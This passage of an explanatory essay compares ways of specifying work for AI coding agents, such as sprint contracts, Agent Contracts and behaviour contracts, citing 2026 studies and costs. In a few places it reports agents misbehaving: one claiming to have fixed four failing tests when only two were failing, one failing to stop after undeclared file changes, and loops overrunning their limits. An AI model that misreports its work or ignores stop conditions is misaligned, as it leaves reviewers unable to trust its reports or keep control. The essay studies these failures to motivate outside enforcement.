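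In one scenario from North's *What's in a Story?*, a customer with $10 in the account asks for $20. The machine should refuse, display an insufficient funds message and return the card, and the balance should then be $20. North must have meant $10, and a human developer would probably correct the slip. An agent that followed the text exactly would build a machine that adds $10 to the account after refusing a withdrawal, and its tests would pass. A second reader could catch the error without knowing anything about banking, by noticing that the numbers don't match.

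*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) provides some evidence of how much a reviewer can find. In this workflow for Claude Code, a reviewing agent checks each specification, plan and task list against a fixed set of defects, and the user must then approve the document before the next stage starts. The reviewer is told to expect no defects most of the time, but in the four projects with surviving reports, it found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents at the first review.

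The sample is small, and Abdo and Brom ran all the projects themselves. They had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether fixing the defects led to better work. It also counts what the reviewer reported as blocking, which is not necessarily what a user would care about.

Other methods can also have someone challenge the specification. North's tester has a similar role, and any team can add a reviewer to Spec Kit. Sprint contracts differ in making the review a condition for starting and giving it to the agent that will later test the work. This is an advantage when people only skim specifications, since the harness can have the evaluator go through every criterion. But North's tester talks with the person who wants the feature, whereas the evaluator in Anthropic's harness has only the planner's specification.

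### Budgets, deadlines and ways to end

Some contracts govern how an agent may behave as well as what it delivers. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) starts from a reported incident in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days before anyone noticed. Anthropic's published procedure for negotiating a sprint contract has no limit on rounds, so in principle it could fail in the same way.

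Ye and Tan define a contract with seven parts:

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

*I* describes acceptable inputs and *O* the required output, including a minimum quality. *S* lists the tools and skills the agent may use. *R* sets budgets for resources such as tokens, web searches and money, and *T* sets the time allowed. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the work has succeeded.

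Each success condition φ has a weight *w*. Write [φ] for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The agent fulfils the contract when the weighted sum reaches a threshold θ:

*w*₁[φ₁] + *w*₂[φ₂] + … + *w*ₖ[φₖ] ≥ θ

It must do so while its use *c* of every resource stays within the budget *b*, and before the allowed time τ runs out:

*c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every resource *i*, and *t* − *t*_start ≤ τ

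A contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, so a user can distinguish work that succeeded from work that ran out of money or time. A sprint contract has nothing equivalent, although a harness may impose its own limits.

The weighted sum can pass work that fails an essential condition. With eight equal weights and a threshold θ of 0.8, the orders export whose dates the ledger rejects would score 7/8, or 0.875, and count as fulfilled. If the weights add up to 1, a condition is compulsory when its weight is greater than 1 − θ, so the ledger import would need a weight above 0.2. Giving it 0.3 and each of the other seven conditions 0.1 would work, but a file could still fail two of those seven and pass. Setting θ to 1 makes every condition compulsory, as in an ordinary sprint contract.

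Ye and Tan's largest experiment tested the contract's resource limits more than its success criteria. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it, with and without a contract. Under the contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and were kept informed of how much they had used. Without it, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use was 3,461 tokens with the contract and 34,606 without it. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.13) or a real loss. Because the contract changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which of them saved the tokens.

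A token budget is also not an exact ceiling. The harness gets a call's token count only after the call finishes, so the monitor can reliably prevent only the next call. In another experiment, the monitor stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000.

The framework also covers agents that delegate work to other agents. The budgets an agent hands out must not add up to more than its own, and Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected needs. In 50 trials with a chain of three agents, the allocated budgets never exceeded the total budget.

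### Splitting work until somebody can check it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a person or agent may delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If checking the result would be too subjective, costly or complex, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test, though some parts may have to go to people.

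Anthropic's sprints follow the features in the planner's specification, so the agents may not discover that a chunk is hard to check until they negotiate its contract. Contract-first decomposition divides the work according to the available checks. But checkable parts don't always add up to a useful whole. An agent could split the original orders export into reading the orders, writing a valid file and running every week, then test each part perfectly without mentioning the ledger. Splitting also doesn't always help with matters of taste, such as how a melody sounds.

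The proposal also goes further than a sprint contract on authority and accountability. Before work starts, the parties agree how much freedom the agent has, including whether it may delegate work, how often it reports, and who may inspect its data. The proposed contract penalizes breaches, compensates the agent's side for cancelled work, and allows that side to renegotiate after unforeseen events.

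These terms matter most in long chains of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will pass on an ambiguous request without questioning it, so a small misreading at the top spreads down the chain. They want agents that can stop and challenge the request.

Penalties are the hardest part to apply. Ye and Tan point out that most language-model agents exist for only one task, so afterward there is no agent left to penalize. Their system stops the agent, records what happened and traces responsibility to whoever allocated the budget. Penalties make more sense if they fall on the company that runs the agent. Intelligent delegation is a design for future markets of agents, and the paper proposing it does not show that these terms would work in practice.

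### Contracts with a named owner

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Yang Song, 2026) proposes behaviour contracts for agents that do the same job for months while their model, data and rules change, such as approving product reviews or handling customers' requests. It adapts Meyer's terms so that preconditions become the evidence the agent needs and the authority of whoever is asking. Postconditions become a set of acceptable outcomes, and invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces.

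A behaviour contract has five parts:

*b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*)

*C* is the context, including required evidence and permissions, *I* is the request, and *A* is the set of acceptable outcomes. *V* is the procedure for judging a run, which can return "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate". *G* sets limits on time, cost and the use of tools. The written version also lists what the agent must do and must not do, and when it must do one of the following:

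- **Clarify:** ask the caller what an ambiguous request means.
- **Abstain:** withhold a conclusion because evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- **Escalate:** pass the decision to an accountable person.

Every contract names a business owner, who approves the intended behaviour, and an engineering lead, who is responsible for testing it. A contract must pass review to count as approved, so its author can't just declare it ready. A sprint contract between two agents, by contrast, has no one in either role. If a wrong file reaches the ledger, the document doesn't show who should have prevented it.

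Yang Song also insists that missing evidence is different from evidence that something is absent. The orders contract doesn't fully account for this difference. The clerk asked for a file with only a header row in a quiet week, so that she could tell it from a failed run. But if the script can't reach the shop's database and treats the failed lookup as "no invoices", it will produce the same file. The contract must require the script to alert the clerk and write no file when it can't read the invoices or refunds.

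The strongest argument for enforcing limits outside the model comes from two other studies. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the main agent had to check for undeclared file changes after each block of tasks and stop if it found any. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases. Abdo and Brom also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which a loop with a limit of 30 rounds ran for 67 because the limit was only in the prompt. Yang Song presents no comparable data on behaviour contracts, only two illustrative cases, and acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment.

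### The practices side by side

| Practice | Who writes it | When | What it covers | Who checks the work | Failure it catches best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-driven development | The programmer | Just before each piece of code | One behaviour at a time | The computer | Code that departs from its author's intention |
| Given-When-Then criteria | The person who wants the feature, with an analyst, a tester and a developer | Before the feature | One feature | Automated tests | A feature that does not serve its purpose |
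| Definition of Done | The organisation or team | Once, for all work | Every piece of work | The team | Half-finished work |
| Design by contract | The programmer | With the code | One routine or class | The running program | A call or result that breaks the terms |
| Specification-driven development | Usually an agent, from a person's prompt | Before coding | One feature or change | Mostly tests written by agents | Guesswork about a loosely described feature |
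| Feature list with flags | The initializer agent | At the start of the project | A whole application | The agent that builds it | Forgotten features |
| Plan mode | The agent that will do the work | Before editing | One task | The user | A poor approach, if the user spots it |
| Sprint contract | The generator, after the evaluator's objections | Before each chunk | One chunk | The evaluator | Missed requirements and weak tests |
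| Agent Contracts | Whoever delegates the task | Before the agent starts | One agent's run | A monitor outside the agent | Runaway spending |
| Contract-first decomposition | Whoever delegates the task | Before assigning it | The largest part that somebody can verify | A proof, a test or a person | Work that nobody can check |
| Behaviour contract | A business owner and an engineering lead | Before release, with later revisions | An agent's continuing conduct | Tests, outside controls and monitoring | Guesses from missing evidence, and actions beyond the agent's authority |

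### What suits the orders export

Given-When-Then criteria, written with the clerk, suit the orders export best. The original request failed because nobody had asked what the file was for, and this is the only practice in the table whose standard form requires both stating a purpose and discussing it with the person who has it. The criteria also take little effort for a job of this size. The clerk can read a scenario and say whether it is right, and a program can run it as a test.

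The contract developed for the export is already a mixture of these two practices. The evaluator's review is still worth adding, because the evaluator found that the original criteria did not cover a quiet week and that one test would have accepted an empty file. Test-driven development could help the generator write the script, but the generator can decide whether to use it. A full set of specification, plan and task documents would probably be longer than the script itself. The export has too few features to need a list with flags, and once the script is running, there is no agent whose behaviour needs a contract.

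The other practices contribute three short additions. Design by contract suggests a precondition that the shop has entered all of the week's invoices before the script runs. The rule about missing evidence comes from behaviour contracts, and Agent Contracts supply a budget and a limit on rounds of negotiation. For the late refund, under the new ledger layout, the scenario would read:

- **Given** that the ledger already holds an invoice from the previous week,
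- **when** the shop refunds $10 on that invoice,
- **then** the next file has a separate row with the original invoice number, $10 refunded and an empty cell for the amount invoiced.

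## Deciding when a contract is worth its cost

The orders contract has eight criteria and several later additions, and the clerk has had to answer questions about it more than once. That is a lot of preparation for a script that writes one small file a week. Few experiments test whether such preparation is worthwhile, and in the closest one the agents' work was just as correct without it.

### A pilot in which every run passed

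In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave coding agents ten small tasks in a web service of about 600 lines. The tasks involved fixing failing tests and validation bugs, adding missing tests, reorganising code and correcting documentation. Half of the paired runs started from the kind of request a competent colleague would write. The other half started from a contract that gave the same task information under fixed headings and also stated what the agent was allowed to do and what evidence it had to report. No second agent reviewed or negotiated the contract, so the pilot tests a written agreement but not the full sprint-contract procedure.

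Of the 64 runs, 60 formed 30 pairs with the same task and model, and the other four used a contract that also prescribed the report's layout. Hidden tests checked each result. If the task was to write tests, a program deliberately broke the code to see whether the agent's new tests would fail. Three model reviewers scored every result without being told which kind of instruction the agent had received, for a total of 192 reviews.

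| | Ordinary request | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that passed the hidden checks | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Runs that changed files they should not have | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence for the reviewer (5 is best) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 is best) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reports that explained each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that stated known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
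| Time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

The first row shows a ceiling effect, because no instruction can improve on 30 passes out of 30. The pilot therefore can't show whether contracts prevent failures on tasks that agents sometimes get wrong, and Schmalbach wants the next study to use harder tasks. But it suggests that a good request is enough for correct work on small, clear tasks with both models he used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5.

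Working with a contract took 13% more tokens and 38% more time, but it gave reviewers better evidence. Their evidence scores rose by 0.83 points on average, with 22 pairs improving and none getting worse. Part of this gain follows from the design, because the contract required the evidence that reviewers then looked for. Agents rarely provided it without being asked. None of the 60 paired runs produced a section on remaining risks, but all four runs whose contract required one did. A user might get much of the benefit by adding a line to an ordinary request that asks for the reason behind each change and any known limitations, though the pilot did not test this.

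Evidence matters most when the person responsible for the work did not do it. A maintainer who merges a correct change with a one-line report must either trust the agent or repeat its checks. A fuller report helps only if it is accurate. In one run without a contract, the agent claimed to have repaired four failing login tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed. The reviewers may also have rewarded length, since reports under a contract were about twice as long. Schmalbach did not measure review time, so we don't know whether a contract would save a reviewer more than the 12.5 seconds it adds to each run.

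Haiku's evidence score rose by 1.00 points and Sonnet's by 0.75. Sonnet gained less because it already wrote better reports unprompted. Schmalbach describes the effect as roughly twice as large for the weaker model, but the ratio varies by measure, from about 1.3 for evidence to 4 for confidence and 5 for ambiguity. With only ten Haiku pairs, the difference between the models is at most suggestive.

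One small drawback of the contracts was that agents sometimes wrote more tests than the task needed, and a few reviewers marked them down for it. Schmalbach therefore advises stating whether extra thoroughness is welcome. All of these scores come from one family of models. The reviewers were Sonnet 4.6, and a Claude-based assistant ran the study, which Schmalbach designed, and drafted the paper.

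### The game maker, with and without a harness

A contract can help more when the job is harder. Rajasekaran, the engineer who built Anthropic's harness, compares two attempts at the retro game maker in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). Both attempts used Claude Opus 4.5 and the same one-sentence request.

| | Time | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appear but do not respond to keys |
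| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with rough physics |

The harness cost 22 times as much and took 18 times as long. Some of that money paid for repairs that resulted directly from a contract. One criterion required the fill tool to cover a rectangle with tiles when the user dragged the mouse across it. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag. The code had a function for filling the whole area but did not trigger it properly.

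Even so, the comparison can't show how much the contract contributed, because the single agent also had no planner, no evaluator and no sprints. The planner enlarged the job to 16 features, so the two attempts were aiming at different products. An evaluator without a contract would probably have noticed that the characters did not move, since it only had to press a key. Each setup was also run only once, and $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, one of which might have worked. Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment, not as an efficient way to build an application.

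To measure the contract's effect, an experiment would have to compare versions with and without the negotiation, keep the planner, evaluator and sprints in both, and run each version several times. Anthropic has not published such a test.

### What Anthropic removed

Rajasekaran next tried to simplify the harness. He first cut it back radically, but he couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with the new model he dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application after the build instead of after every sprint. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

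He does not say whether contract negotiation was removed too, but it probably was, because the contracts belonged to the sprints. However, when asked about the planner's role, Prabaker and Wilson describe the generator and the evaluator as negotiating features, tests and contracts, and it is unclear which version of the harness they mean. The removal of sprints is good evidence that a stronger model needs less help dividing up its work, but weak evidence about whether it still benefits from agreeing on what success means.

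The simplified harness built the music production program, with these costs:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
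| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, while the two later builds cost $42.77, so most of the extra expense came from acting on what the evaluator found. Besides the clips that users couldn't drag and the record button that recorded nothing, the evaluator reported that the instruments had no control panels and that users couldn't split a clip. Its first report noted that the specification explicitly required the missing interactions. A high-level specification was therefore enough to expose those gaps, whether or not a contract also listed them.

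The total is well below the game maker's $200, but the two programs are too different for that to measure what the simplification saved.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task lies beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Most of the build met that condition with Opus 4.5, but only the harder parts did with Opus 4.6, and the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for the rest. The same reasoning probably applies to the criteria in a contract, since a criterion that the model would meet anyway only adds the work of writing and checking it.

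### Tests on other models

Later studies have tested plans and specifications, which are close relatives of the contract. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four models the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with and without a plan that the agent writes at the start and updates as it works:

| Model | Success without plan | Success with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
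| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the weakest model's change in success was statistically significant. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% without a plan to 28% with one. The two strongest models succeeded about as often with or without a plan, but the plan cut their costs by around 30%, mainly because they spent less time checking code they had already changed. A sprint contract is unlikely to save money this way, because it adds checks.

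Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, varied the specification instead. He ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified issues, with twelve versions of each task description, for a total of 2,700 runs. Cutting a full specification to a bare user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7% (90% interval 5.1% to 58.7%) and had no measurable effect on success. But success rates were also close to their ceiling in this test, since the agent solved four of the five issues at least 98% of the time. Runs cost roughly 12 to 56 cents on average, depending on how much thinking the model was set to do, so a full specification saves only cents per run, not counting the work of writing it.

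When sections were removed one at a time, only removing the Given-When-Then examples had a clear effect. Without them, the agent needed 7% more turns on average, 20% more at the lowest thinking effort and 2% more at the highest. Removing the section headed "success criteria" made no measurable difference. This seems to be only weak evidence against sprint contracts, because the success criteria in the specification that Smékal prints largely repeat requirements found elsewhere in it, so the agent lost little without them. The examples in that specification also came with code that reproduced the bug.

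Kimi K3 depended far more on a complete instruction in TiGanEval. Smékal's user stories left out detail but still described the behaviour the user wanted, whereas TiGanEval's incomplete instructions left out whole requirements. So a contract helps a capable model more by adding facts it lacks than by restating facts it already has.

A shared contract made a much bigger difference in *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026), which describes a system where several agents work at once to build small programs. The contract lists the requirements, the files, and the classes and functions each file must provide, and each agent reads it instead of the other agents' code. Lin and colleagues scored each game on whether it started, responded to the player and followed its rules, and averaged the results over ten runs. Removing the contract lowered the score from 100% to 65% for a shooting game called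 Plane Battle and from 100% to 85% for the board game Gomoku. About 18% of the planned subtasks were also missing from the finished work.

The agents used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, limited to 16,000 tokens of context, and saw each other's work mainly through the contract. Removing it was therefore more like cutting off their communication than skipping a discussion of what success means. On a harder game that needed at least 15 files, the system scored 47% with its contract, while Google's Gemini Studio, which had a far larger context window and no such contract, scored 63%.

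The result is still relevant to harnesses in which several agents build parts of one product. In one Plane Battle run, the agent writing the collision code assumed a player had a width and a height, but another agent followed the contract, which listed only position and health. A reviewing agent noticed the mismatch and added the dimensions to the contract. A single agent writing the whole program would have been less likely to create this problem.

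### The case for a light brief

In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison gave Claude Fable a short brief for a game about a raccoon heist. He wanted it to be fun, "a little surprising" and pleasing to look at. He made no technology choices and told the model not to ask him for design decisions, because he wanted to see whether it could produce a complete game without further input. He asked it to save its work often so he could preview it.

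A contract would have helped him little, because nobody can specify a surprise in advance, a dull game would have wasted little more than tokens, and he could judge each version by playing it.

Three broader considerations also favor a short brief. People often find out what they want by seeing a first version, which an agent can now produce quickly. Some of the benefit of a specification comes from the thinking that goes into it. In Garg's experiment, strong models did as well when they simply reasoned about edge cases first, and Onagh and Nayebi attribute their result to the whole activity of specifying, including planning and reflection, and not to the wording alone. Long documents can also go out of date. An article on the publisher O'Reilly's website warns that an agent may try to obey both an old design document and the code that has since replaced it. The article recommends deleting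 the build plan once the code and tests exist, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as the business reason for a rule.

The same article argues that a rough request creates more work for the user than it seems to. The agent starts at once, but the user then has to review the output, explain what they meant, ask for changes and review it again. The user is doing the checking that an automated test could do without getting tired. TiGanEval supports this point, since Kimi K3 completed fewer tasks after three rounds of complaints than in one attempt with the full instruction.

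O'Reilly's article offers no data, but its advice on how much to specify fits the experiments reasonably well. It recommends that contracts for exploratory work set limits without prescribing the outcome, and that contracts for predictable work, such as data transformations, include more detail because tests are easy to write and save repeated review. It also recommends a contract wherever one agent hands work to another.

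### A decision procedure

The choice comes down to comparing what a contract saves with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance of a wrong result from a plain request and *q* the chance with a contract. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong result, *S* the reviewing effort that the contract saves, and *K* the full cost of writing, agreeing and checking it. A contract is worth having when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* + *S* > *K*

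In Schmalbach's pilot, the tests detected no difference between *p* and *q*, so any net benefit from the contract would have to come from *S*, which he did not measure. For the game maker, *p* was clearly high, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the contract. Users will usually have to estimate these quantities, and four questions can help.

1. **How difficult is the task for this model?** Recent attempts at similar work are the best guide. If the model usually succeeds from a plain request, a separate evaluator adds little. Difficulty also includes knowing what to build, so an easy program with unusual local rules still needs those rules in writing.
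2. **What would a wrong result cost?** A mistake that somebody notices immediately and can undo needs little protection. One that goes unnoticed, repeats every week or can't be reversed justifies a contract even when it is unlikely.
3. **How easily can somebody check the result?** If a program can decide, turn the criteria into tests, because they are cheap to run again. If success is a matter of taste, ask for early versions instead of detailed criteria. If nobody can check the result, a contract will not fix that, and a person should keep control of the task or split it up.
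4. **Who must review the work?** Users who will judge the result themselves can often skip the paperwork. If somebody else has to approve it or answer for it, the agent should at least report what it changed, why, which tests it ran and what it left uncertain.

Some tasks need less than a full sprint contract. If the work needs better review, a list of required evidence can be enough. If local knowledge is missing, a short set of criteria agreed with the person who has it can be enough. Separate contracts for each chunk of work make sense when the job is long, the model tends to lose track of the task, and an early mistake would spoil later work.

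The answers also change as models improve, so a team should repeat the comparison when it adopts a new model. Rajasekaran's method of removing one component at a time is a sensible way to do this. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* offers a simpler approach, which is to loosen specifications that never constrain the agent and narrow the work when they often do.

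A criterion that the agent never violates may still be useful, because it may be preventing violations. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues on mathematical proofs, merely showing the agent the rules prevented most of its false gains. A team should therefore run some tasks without a criterion before concluding that it is unnecessary.

### The orders export and a one-line fix

Suppose the script that produces the orders export also sends the clerk an alert when it can't read the invoices, and the alert contains a spelling mistake. Correcting it is a one-line fix. The two jobs compare as follows:

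| Question | Orders export | Spelling fix in the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How difficult is it? | The code is easy, but the ledger's rules are not obvious | Trivial |
| What would a mistake cost? | Hours of manual entry, or wrong accounts every week | Almost nothing |
| How easily can somebody check it? | Easily, with a test ledger | At a glance |
| Who must review it? | A clerk who does not read code | Whoever asked for the fix |
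| What agreement does it need? | A short contract agreed with the clerk | A plain request |

The formula gives the same answer with some invented estimates. Suppose a plain request for the export has a 50% chance of producing an unusable file, and a contract reduces that to 10%. A bad file leads to six hours of manual entry and repairs, and the contract takes an hour and a half of people's time. The expected saving is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 hours, so the contract saves time overall even if it makes review no faster. If a bad file led to less than 3.75 hours of work, the contract would take more time than it saved. For the spelling fix, a 1% chance of losing ten minutes is an expected loss of six seconds, which is less time than it takes to agree on a contract.

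The export does not need the rest of Anthropic's harness, because a planner would have little to expand and the job is too small for sprints. The main risk is that the agent doesn't know a rule, which the clerk can supply, so one review of the criteria before the work and one evaluation after it should be enough.

However, the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Correcting a misspelled column heading is also a one-line fix, but if the ledger recognises columns by name, the corrected file may fail to import. The existing contract already requires the test ledger to accept the file, so the user does not need to negotiate a new one. Running that check again takes almost no effort.
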